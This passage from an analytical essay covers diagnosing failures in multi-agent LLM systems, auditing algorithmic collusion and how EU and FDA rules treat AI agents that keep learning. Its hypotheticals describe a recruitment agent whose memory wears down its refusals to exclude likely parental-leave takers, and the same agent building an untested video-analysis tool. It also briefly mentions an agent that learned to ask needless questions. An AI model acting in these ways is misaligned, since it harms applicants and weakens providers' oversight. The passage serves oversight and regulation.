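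Newer models did better on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). On transcripts averaging nine steps, the best model named the right agent in 66.7% of cases, and another named the right step in 52.4%. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, the best scores were 82.1% for the agent and 39.3% for the step. The percentages for the longer transcripts are consistent with a test set of only 28 cases, so the best step score probably represents 11 correct answers.

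Models may also contain more information than they give in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 7B, and the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short transcripts. The model's own answers were right in 14.3% at best. A provider could use this method only if it can read the model's internals and has failures that people have already labelled.

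Better records help identify the source of a failure about as much as better models do. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with records of everything each agent read and wrote. With the full record, their main method identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system's configuration, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning parts of the task raised step accuracy to 33.3%. The hospital's provider has a full record of its own agent but only the outputs of the wholesaler's, so it should expect to do worse than the full-record figures.

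All these scores measure agreement with a label, and the label depends on a convention for assigning blame. Most benchmarks look for a decisive step, meaning one that would have turned failure into success if corrected. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one failure may contain several such steps. In the glove order, correcting either agent would have kept the price at €4.10 or less. A rule that blames the earliest decisive step would pick the wholesaler's offer at 09:02, only because sellers quote a price before buyers accept it. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead blame an agent whose job is to check the others if it misses a mistake it should have caught. Their rule might pick the hospital's agent.

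Shah shows that when a harm requires two errors and an investigator tests them one at a time, each error looks fully responsible if the other stays in place and harmless if the other is removed. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over both situations. For the glove price, removing the note saves 5 cents with version 5.1 and 50 cents with version 5.2, an average of 27.5. Replacing version 5.2 saves 10 cents without the note and 55 cents with it, an average of 32.5. The two averages add up to the full 60 cents. They are a fair way to divide a bill, but the method itself splits the 45-cent interaction equally, so the split is not evidence of who behaved badly. Shah has tested the software only on artificial examples with known answers.

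Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether the repair works, not by whether it matches a label. They avoid labels because research they cite found that always naming the last step would be right 67 to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. They gave 13 models 62 failures from a simulated retailer's back office, averaging 66 steps. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though the differences between models were too small to rank them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of five models at intervening in live ones.

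Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can work without removing the cause. The hospital's agent could have avoided the €4.60 price by buying from the wholesaler that advertised €4.05, and this would have been a good repair whatever had raised the price. A monitor can test repairs to limit the damage quickly, but the four-way replay gives better evidence of interaction.

### Auditing a seller from its own records

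In a market with many sellers, an investigator may be unable to replay anything. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that needs only one seller's records and no access to any rival's software. It asks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given what everyone else charged. The answer is the seller's calibrated regret:

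*R* = max over *σ* of (1/*T*) Σₜ [(*σ*(*p*ₜ) − *c*) *x*ₜ(*σ*(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *p*ₜ the price in round *t*, *c* the cost of one unit, and *x*ₜ(*p*) the quantity the seller would have sold at price *p* in that round. The rule *σ* replaces prices, for example by using €4.40 whenever the seller charged €4.60.

The two glove wholesalers each earn 10 a week at the high price. Either would earn 12 by undercutting the other that week, so its regret is 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 5. A wholesaler that raised its price alone would earn only 2, so its regret is zero. The test is designed to exclude any retaliation in later weeks. Regret is therefore positive whether learning programs keep prices high through threats or through failure to explore, and the test can be used without determining which.

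The replacement rule has to treat each price separately. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that can recognise customers with little to spend. It charges those customers 0.30 and colludes with its rival to charge everyone else 0.66. No single price for all customers would have earned the seller more, so a test that checks only single prices would miss the collusion. The audit detects it because replacing every 0.66 with 0.60 would have earned more.

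The difficulty is that nobody observes what the seller would have sold at other prices. The audit estimates this from the seller's own experiments. If the pricing program chose €4.40 with a probability of 5%, each sale at €4.40 counts twenty times, which gives the right answer on average. The seller must therefore log the price, the quantity sold and the probability of every price in each round, and it must try every price now and then. The number of rounds that suffices is

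*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/*α*) × (*k* *p*ₘₐₓ/*r*)² × (1/*π* + 1)²

for *k* possible prices, a highest price *p*ₘₐₓ, an error probability *α*, a tolerated regret *r* and a smallest probability *π* of trying any price. With ten prices, *α* = 5%, *r* at 5% of the highest price and *π* = 1%, this comes to about 6.8 billion rounds. The audit also adds a safety margin to the estimated regret, so a seller with far fewer data fails even if it competes. An online marketplace might have enough transactions if it used fewer prices and a looser threshold. A wholesaler with a few hundred orders a week does not.

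*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller try every price. To estimate sales at an untried price, the newer audit uses the sales at the next lower price the seller tried. Since customers buy no more when the price rises, this can overstate the regret but not understate it, so a colluding seller gains nothing by leaving prices out.

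According to the same work, the audit's most serious weakness is that the regulator may not know the seller's costs. In a simulation, two Q-learning sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, where competition would have produced 0.50 and 0.55. At the true cost of 0.10, one seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, twice an illustrative threshold of 0.006. But if the regulator thought a cost of 0.30 was possible, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed, because high prices look competitive for a company with high costs. The audit will also fail an honest seller whose program simply prices badly.

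### Errors that many agents share

An audit of a single seller or buyer also misses harm caused by correlations in how several of them behave. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, consider an auction that the highest bidder wins. If two buyers each bid at random between €0 and €1, the higher bid averages 67 cents when the bids are independent and 50 cents when they always match. Matching bids therefore lose the seller 17 cents on average, but each buyer's bids follow the same distribution in both cases, so no test of a single buyer's bids can detect the difference, however long the record. Xu and colleagues find that the regret audit would probably miss it too, because the effect falls within the ordinary noise of honest bidding.

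They then looked for such matching in 60 bidding agents built on 20 language models, each under three different sets of instructions. After removing the variation that an order's public details could explain, they found a correlation of 0.053 between bids by two agents on the same model, compared with 0.0001 for agents on different models. The same-model correlation is weak, but nobody had told the agents to match their bids. Different models can also make similar errors. Xu and colleagues cite research in which the forecasting errors of three separately developed models correlated at 0.77 to 0.78.

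A monitor can measure shared errors by comparing how often two agents fail on the same tasks with how often they would by chance. If each fails on 5% of tasks, independent agents would fail together on 0.25%. If they fail together on 3%, the correlation is (0.03 − 0.0025)/(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.58. Small correlations also matter in large groups. If the errors of each pair of *n* agents have a correlation of *ρ*, the group's average error varies as much as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.05, 200 agents are equivalent by this measure to about 18 independent ones. A market with 200 such buyers would have far less protection against a common mistake than one with 200 independent buyers.

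A high correlation is not proof of collusion or contagion, for the same reason that Pat's and Lee's weights were not. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in auctions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Pairs of bidders that they treated as honest were so similar that a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on the data. Collecting more bids would not lower this threshold. They suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of looking for conspiracies. The 40 bidding identities in their data belonged to 23 operators, and counting operators instead of identities raised a standard measure of market concentration by 247.5%.

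Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that banning all correlation between learning programs would be a mistake. They prove that, for a broad class of these programs, there are markets where programs that make full use of what they observe inevitably generate useful information about one another. A rule requiring complete independence would therefore also forbid some programs that compete properly.

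Other population measures concern the shape of the network. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest tracking which tasks groups of agents can do that no member can do alone, and whether the agents form stable clusters with heavy traffic. They worry that advanced general abilities could emerge in a network without anyone noticing. An ordinary monitor could also look for shared habits first in clusters of agents that deal mostly with one another.

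### When to stop before knowing the cause

Some harms happen too quickly for any of these methods, including replay, to help. Nugteren gives the 2010 "Flash Crash" as a precedent. One sell order set off reactions among trading programs that temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no single program had malfunctioned.

A provider can decide whether to pause an agent without knowing which system is at fault. Let *q* be the probability that the pairing is causing harm, *L* the loss until the investigation ends, and *C* the cost of pausing. Pausing makes sense if *qL* is greater than *C*. If the hospital overpays by 60 cents on each of 200 boxes a week, it loses €120 a week. If staff can place the order by phone for €30, the provider should pause the agent for that wholesaler once it thinks harm is more than 25% likely. Blaming the wholesaler would require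 much stronger evidence.

The same reasoning suggests several triggers for stopping an agent. When a harm is grave and irreversible, such as the publication of patients' files, *L* is so large that one case should be enough. When a loss compounds, its growth rate matters more than its present size. An error that grows by a fifth every two nights, for example, is about fifteen times as large after a month. A jump in failures shared by many customers' agents should count for more than the same number of scattered failures, because the next common mistake could reach all those agents. A provider should also stop an agent that does consequential work if it can no longer record the agent's state, because it could not investigate whatever happened next. For slower losses, a sequential alarm can determine when to stop the agent.

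The pause should cover as little as possible. Stopping one pairing leaves the hospital free to buy elsewhere, whereas stopping every purchasing agent at once could cause a shortage. The provider needs to save the agent's memory and open messages before the pause, or the evidence will be lost. If many hospitals are affected and the harm is mild enough to allow a few days' delay, the provider can pause the pairing at a randomly chosen group of them first. If overpayments then stop at those hospitals and continue at the others, the provider has evidence that the pairing was causing them.

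## When the law treats a learning system as a changed product

Before a provider restarts a paused agent, it needs to know whether the agent is still the product it was allowed to sell. EU product law ties that permission to an assessment of the product at one point in time. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show before sale, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. An agent that rewrites its memory every day has no fixed version for this assessment to cover.

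The hospital's purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, so a better test of these rules is an agent that ranks job applicants for a retailer, learns from recruiters' ratings and keeps notes. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and its requirements will apply to such systems from December 2027. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the Act marked with the July 2026 changes, the provider of a recruitment system carries out the conformity assessment itself. This assessment has no expiry date, whereas a certificate issued by an outside body, as for some biometric systems, lasts at most four or five years, after which even an unchanged system needs to be reassessed.

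### The Act's rules on learning

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets the system change during use. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes this to include building up memory and adjusting to feedback. A provider may therefore sell an agent that learns, and the Act still covers it.

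Article 3(23) determines which changes call for a new assessment. A change after release is a substantial modification if

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and
- it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. However, Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, lets a manufacturer keep the tests and documents for everything the change did not affect.

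Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires the description to cover the planned changes in detail and the technical means of keeping the system compliant throughout. The provider must also tell deployers about the planned changes in the instructions for use.

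Articles 3(23) and 43(4) do not quite match. A provider can foresee that notes will alter an agent's behaviour without determining how. Such a change might fall outside the definition in Article 3(23), which excludes changes the provider foresaw, but it would not qualify for the exemption in Article 43(4). That exemption also removes only the need for a new assessment. If a planned change makes the system break the requirements, Article 20 still obliges the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

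Under Article 15(4), if a system continues to learn, its provider must design it to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the screening agent favours applicants from certain schools and the retailer hires from the top of its list. If the agent then learns from the records of the people hired, those records will reinforce its bias. The wording is broad enough to include a loop that runs through another company's system, such as an applicant's agent that learns which phrases the screening agent rewards. But it covers only "possibly biased outputs", and many harmful loops, such as two agents driving up a price, involve no bias in the usual sense. For those, a provider would have to rely on the article's more general duty to make systems resilient to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

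### Scheduled retraining within stated limits

Suppose the provider retrains the screening agent every month on the latest twelve months of applications. At the first assessment, it documented this schedule and two limits: accuracy of at least 90% on a fixed set of tests, and a gap of at most two percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women. Article 43(4) exempts a new version with 91% accuracy and a gap of 1.5 points from another assessment.

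A version with a gap of three points falls outside the plan. It is then a substantial modification if it affects compliance, but the Act gives no figure for an acceptable gap. The provider can avoid the question by not releasing that version, which is a large advantage of retraining on a schedule.

Without a documented plan, the same retraining is harder to classify. Schnurr gives the example of an HR department that retrains its system on a year of new applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups, and leaves open how to classify the change. It is also unclear what baseline a plan may use. The Act does not expressly forbid a plan that compares each version only with the previous one, which would allow bio-creep. However, the exemption refers to changes and performance that the provider determined at the *initial* assessment, and limits that move with every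 update hardly fit that description.

A planned change to one AI system can also cause errors in another that nobody has changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, another uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly people. But the other two systems may now receive scores outside the range their vendors validated them for, and the unchanged ward system may miss patients who are getting worse. No single system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, since the definition concerns "a change to an AI system" and the recalibration was planned. The first vendor could limit how far its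 scores may move, but it would have to know what range the other systems can handle.

### A memory that weakens refusals

Suppose that the screening agent, when first sold, refused to exclude applicants who might soon take parental leave, and some recruiters rated these refusals poorly. After three months, the agent's notes record that this retailer wants shortlists without objections, and the agent now excludes these applicants when recruiters ask, although nobody has released an update. Stored strategies had a comparable effect on the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

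Reassessment probably follows, but a provider could dispute each step of the argument. It might contend that the agent has not changed, because it was built to take notes. This is weak, since Article 3(23) covers any change to the system, whoever or whatever causes it, and the notes now help determine what the agent does. The provider might also say it foresaw the change because its documentation mentions memory. If that were enough, one sentence about memory would exempt anything the agent might learn. The better reading is that the provider must foresee the change in behaviour, not just the mechanism behind it.

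Whether the change affects compliance is less certain. The Act does not require a system to refuse improper requests. The loss of refusals matters legally if the provider relied on them as a safeguard in its risk management, or if the agent no longer performs consistently over its lifetime, as Article 15 requires. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, also calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3(23) applies when compliance "is affected". Under the recital's wording, a provider might have to act at the first sign of erosion, while the article's wording might not require action until the agent had passed some threshold. The article has legal force, though courts use recitals to interpret it.

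Nannini and colleagues consider changes of this kind the hardest for the Act to handle. They separate behaviour that the provider anticipated and tested, such as looking up documents, from retraining on live use and from what they call emergent drift, such as when memory gradually changes what an agent does. A provider that cannot restore earlier states of the agent cannot distinguish drift from ordinary random variation, so it cannot tell whether a substantial modification has occurred. They conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents with untraceable drift. They wrote this in April 2026, before the requirements were postponed, so their conclusion will apply only once the requirements take effect. Their reading of the requirements is persuasive, because a provider that cannot detect a loss of compliance can hardly show that its system has remained compliant.

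### An agent that gains a new tool

If the screening agent uses a calendar tool for the first time, it does not need to be reassessed as long as its provider documented and tested the tool. Nannini and colleagues treat an agent's choice of tools from a documented catalogue as anticipated behaviour.

In Schnurr's main recruitment example, by contrast, the retailer's HR department adds a tool from outside the catalogue to analyse applicants' videos, and also starts using the system on existing staff who want promotion. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover them. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

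Suppose instead that the agent writes the video tool itself, because recruiters rated its rankings more highly when it commented on how applicants came across. The effect on applicants is the same. The change probably affects compliance, since nobody has tested the tool for accuracy or bias. A new assessment should therefore follow, but it is unclear who has to carry it out. The retailer gave the ratings but did not ask for the tool, and the provider supplied an agent that could write tools but may not know this one exists.

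The other ground for reassessment, a change of intended purpose, hardly fits an agent that changes itself. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the *provider* intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so an agent doesn't change its intended purpose by starting to do something else. Schnurr notes a related problem with general-purpose assistants. An assistant that a company gives all its staff for ordinary office work may take on part of a high-risk task, such as comparing candidates, without anyone choosing to use it that way. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one, but here no company has made that decision. There is also no first assessment to compare the assistant's behaviour against, since an ordinary system doesn't need one.

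### Whether it is still the same system

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that these difficulties come from the old philosophical question of what makes a thing the same thing after its parts have changed. Recital 128 treats a system that has undergone a substantial modification as "a new AI system". Providers and regulators therefore have to judge whether a changed system is still the same one, even if they don't describe this as a question of identity.

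Ferrario's answer is that an AI system remains the same over time if three things stay constant:

- its function, or what its makers designed it to do;
- its trustworthiness profile, the set of requirements that define proper functioning in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and the ability to explain its results;
- its trustworthiness level, a combined measure of how well it meets those requirements.

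In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness rules and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. By Ferrario's criteria, the added fairness rules and explanations altered the system's profile, so the clinicians are right unless the provider planned the changes.

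Ferrario finds that the Act already contains most of this test. The conformity assessment fixes the purpose and the requirements, and a substantial modification marks when the old system ends. But the Act lacks a way to combine the separate measures into one level. Ferrario suggests dividing the possible combinations of scores into a few broad bands and considering a new assessment only when the system moves from one band to another, so small fluctuations would not prompt one.

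A combined level has a serious drawback because an overall score can hide the change that matters, as Kaplan's experiments showed. Ferrario accepts that a temporary fall in one measure could be tolerable if the others remain high. A screening agent that became more accurate but less fair might stay in the same band, even though it must meet each of the Act's requirements. Separate limits for each measure, with some tolerance for noise, would be safer.

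The other half of Ferrario's argument, about whether two systems are the same at a given moment, is more useful for agents with a memory. The Act has no test for this outside the rules for particular products. Suppose the provider sells its screening agent to 500 employers, and one employer's copy stops refusing improper requests. An authority has to decide whether a correction ordered for that copy should extend to the other 499, and whether test results for one copy are evidence about another. Ferrario would compare the copies' purposes and profiles, and then their measured levels at that moment. Since the copies' memories differ, the provider would have to measure each copy, or at least a sample. Ferrario offers this as a way for auditors to think about the question and has not tested it as a procedure.

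### Change as an event and change as a process

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries at release, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for the companies involved. Nannini and colleagues trace the problem to the Blue Guide. Under its test, a software update creates a new product if it changes the original functions or performance in a way the manufacturer did not anticipate, if the hazard changes or the risk increases, and if someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. The test suits firmware updates, which happen on a specific date, but an agent that accumulates notes changes gradually, and nobody supplies it again afterwards. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

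The complaint is partly right. Article 43(4) resolves the point about supply for high-risk systems, because it applies even when the current deployer just keeps using the system. It also mentions continued learning, so the legislators did not overlook it. But they still made the new assessment depend on "a change", and when a system changes gradually, someone has to decide how much change is enough to require one.

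The same difficulty affects the Act's transitional rule. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A screening agent sold in November 2027 could keep learning for years. However differently the agent behaved, its provider could argue that its design had not changed, because learning was part of the original design.

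The best defence of the Act is that a process can have limits even if it has no dates. Schnurr reads Article 43(4) as allowing learning from users and surroundings to continue without a new assessment, provided that the provider anticipated and assessed the resulting changes and that they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. In terms of the update rule, a plan could name several measures, each with a limit *c*ⱼ. Let *U*ⱼ be the upper confidence bound on measure *j* for the proposed new state *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *τ*, *r*). Then

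the agent adopts *s*′ if *U*ⱼ ≤ *c*ⱼ for every *j*, and otherwise keeps *s*

The agent can learn anything that stays within the set limits. Ferrario calls it "practically untenable" to anticipate and analyse every permissible change, which is true, but a list of limits is much shorter than a list of changes.

Enforcing the limits takes a lot of testing. Suppose an agent may comply with at most 1% of improper requests. To be 95% sure that it meets this limit, the provider needs about 300 test requests without a failure. If the provider checks each of 500 customers' agents once a night, before that day's notes take effect, it needs 150,000 test requests a night for this limit alone. A company might afford that, but an agent that complies with only 0.5% of improper requests, well within the limit, would still fail the check on 78% of nights. The provider would need larger tests to pass such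 agents reliably. The limits also cover only what the provider thought to measure. Cursor's agent learned to ask needless questions, which a limit on errors would not have caught.

Rules on planned changes can constrain continuous learning if the limits are measurable, are defined relative to the system the provider first assessed, and apply before the change takes effect. Article 43(4) does not state these conditions. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define their first assessment, and that a provider that carries out its own assessment also judges whether its plan is precise enough.

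### Guidelines that were still missing in mid-2026

The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on several subjects, including substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. The draft the Commission published in May covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves guidance on obligations for later, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* by Bollard, King and colleagues (2026). In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

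Schnurr recommends that they include criteria for when a change affects compliance, a classification of changes to models, tools, safeguards and human oversight, and examples of changes that do and do not affect compliance. EU guidance on medical-device software already uses such examples. For learning agents, the most valuable addition would be worked examples of acceptable plans under Article 43(4), including one for memory.

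Under the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Nannini and colleagues. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that this threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially change a model's behaviour and risks. A similar threshold for agents would be useless, because writing a note takes almost no compute.

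### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration has worked with planned changes for longer. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

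- A description of the modifications. It lists each planned change and specifies whether people or the software itself will put it into effect, and whether it will be the same on every device or differ between sites.
- A modification protocol. It explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria set in advance, and deliver the update.
- An impact assessment. It weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

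One early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists as they take images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its manufacturer used such a plan to cover future modifications.

The main difference from the AI Act is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while the provider of a recruitment system in the EU reviews its own. The American statute also offers some protection against bio-creep. Manufacturers often win clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one, and they may compare it only with the version of the older device that the FDA cleared or approved, not one that has since changed under a plan.

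None of this shows that regulators have solved the problem of continuous learning. In 2019, the FDA wrote that the AI devices it had cleared or approved were typically "locked", meaning that the same input always produces the same result. Its later guidance allows for changes that the software makes automatically. But as of 2025, there was no well-known case of a cleared device that keeps learning from its own patients, and the FDA's public list of AI devices did not indicate which ones adapt in use. At the start of 2026, the agency's position was still based on the 2022 statute and the guidance of August 2025.

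The screening agent's monthly retraining would fit the American format well, but its memory would fit only in part. The manufacturer could declare that changes will be automatic and will differ between sites, but it would also have to specify each type of change and the test it must pass. A note the agent writes after an unexpected conversation could qualify only if the plan limited what such notes may do and the software checked each one before using it.

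## What the rules say about interaction and incidents

Even a good plan for an agent's changes depends on evidence of what the agent does after release. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect that evidence. One sentence of the article also requires them, "where relevant", to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems.

### What Article 72 requires

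Article 72 requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system, based on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The provider must gather and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the high-risk requirements. The duty therefore continues as an agent learns, even if no one releases an update.

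The monitoring must be "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks". Providers will probably cite this to justify doing less, but it can also require them to do more. The article does not set a frequency. A yearly review might suit a system that never changes, but it is unlikely to suit an agent that rewrites its memory every night.

The one exception is for "sensitive operational data" held by law-enforcement authorities that use a system. This is data related to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, where disclosing the data could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exception covers only the data, so the provider must still monitor the system. For example, if a police force uses an agent to judge the reliability of evidence, and that agent reads reports written by another force's agent, the provider may never see the reports that influenced its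 agent.

Makers of products, such as medical devices, that already need post-market monitoring under other EU laws can add the AI Act's monitoring requirements to their existing plans if the result protects people equally well. Some financial institutions have the same choice.

### Which interactions, what method and whose data

Article 72 does not specify which of an agent's relationships with other AI systems the provider has to analyse. The agent that ranks job applicants for a retailer, for example, reads letters written by applicants' AI tools. It may also send its shortlists to a job site, whose own system learns from them who should see the next advertisement. And it is indirectly linked to other employers' screening agents, because the letter-writing tools adapt to what all of these agents reward.

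Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to describe how a system interacts, or can interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, includes unintended uses that may result from interaction with other AI systems, and Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of such misuse. A provider could hardly dismiss an interaction as irrelevant if it has described it in its own documentation or covered it in its risk assessment.

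The purpose of the duty suggests a broader test. Since the provider monitors the system to check that it still complies, an interaction is relevant if a change in the other system, or in how many people use it, could make the monitored system break a requirement. Take again the limit of two percentage points on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. Suppose the gap is 1.5 points among applicants who write their own letters and 3.5 points among those who use an AI tool. If men and women use such tools equally often, and *s* is the share of applicants who do, the overall gap is

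1.5(1 − *s*) + 3.5*s* = 1.5 + 2*s*

At a share of 10%, the gap is 1.7 points and the agent passes. Above 25%, the agent fails, although neither it nor any letter-writing tool has changed. A provider that monitored only the overall gap would not notice the problem until the gap was near the limit, and even then would not know the cause. Monitoring the two groups of letters separately would have revealed the larger gap from the start.

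The Act also does not specify a method, so "analysis" could mean the four-way comparison of old and new agents or a paragraph in an annual review. A proportionate approach would start with a breakdown of results by type of counterpart, which takes less work, and add an experiment only if the breakdown shows a difference that matters.

Getting the data is the hardest part. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide or that the provider may collect from other sources. It does not oblige the maker of a letter-writing tool to disclose anything. That tool is probably not a high-risk system, so its maker probably has no monitoring duty either. The screening agent's provider therefore has to analyse an interaction between two systems using records from only one of them.

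National guidance so far gives more detail on the general monitoring duty than on the sentence about interaction. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guide to monitoring plans. According to the summary in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide recommends continuous indicators with automatic alerts, periodic tests of performance and accuracy, and a plan flexible enough to cope with internal and external changes. An update to another system that the agent interacts with would be an external change, so a provider could cover interaction in such a plan. But the tests in the summary, such as response times and accuracy at recognising objects, measure a single system.

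A vague duty can still be enforceable. For AI systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows fines for infringing any applicable provision. A provider of such a system that ignored a well-known interaction would risk a fine, even though nobody can say exactly how much analysis is enough.

### Logs and the deployer's duties

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. But the article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use and the database that the system searched. For other systems, the provider must decide which events are relevant, so an agent's log might comply without identifying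 the other AI system in an interaction or storing the agent's memory.

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An agent that updates its memory every night changes about 180 times in that period. If a harm takes eight months to surface, both may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and inform the provider where relevant. If the deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately, and then to the authority.

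The words "on the basis of the instructions" give the provider a practical way to obtain data. It can instruct the retailer to record which job site each application came from, whether the applicant declared the use of an AI tool, and when the site announced any updates. A retailer that ignored these instructions would risk breaching its own duty. But the instructions bind only the provider's customers, so the provider can't use them to get data from the companies that make the letter-writing tools.

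### From a binding template to voluntary guidance

The original Article 72 required the European Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, containing a template for monitoring plans and a list of elements to include. The July amendment replaced this with a duty to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Recital 41 of the amending regulation describes the template as voluntary and states that providers will have more freedom to adapt monitoring to their organisations.

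The list of required elements was the natural place to specify what an interaction analysis must contain, although the argument for flexibility has some merit, because a form that suits CV-sorting software may not suit a surgical robot. The Commission can still describe such an analysis in its guidance, but providers will be free to use another method or to argue that the analysis is not relevant to them.

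The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Recital 40 cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Providers of Annex III systems were originally due to have the template six months before their duties began, but they will now have the guidance only three months before, if the Commission meets its deadline.

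The exemption for systems already on sale also covers later sales. Under Recital 39, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A retailer could therefore buy a screening agent in 2029 that is exempt from the monitoring duty because another customer bought the same model in November 2027.

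### Whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply

Sources differ on whether the duties to monitor and to report incidents have already begun. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the date both began to apply to AI in most regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the same date for the Act in general, but lists the rules for high-risk systems as exceptions that start in December 2027 and August 2028.

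Article 113 sets the dates. As amended, it postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to them, as Digital Policy Alert correctly says. Digital Policy Alert is also right that the change brings the duties forward for regulated products. The original Article 113 delayed both the rule that classifies those products and the "corresponding obligations" until August 2027, but the new wording omits the reference to corresponding obligations.

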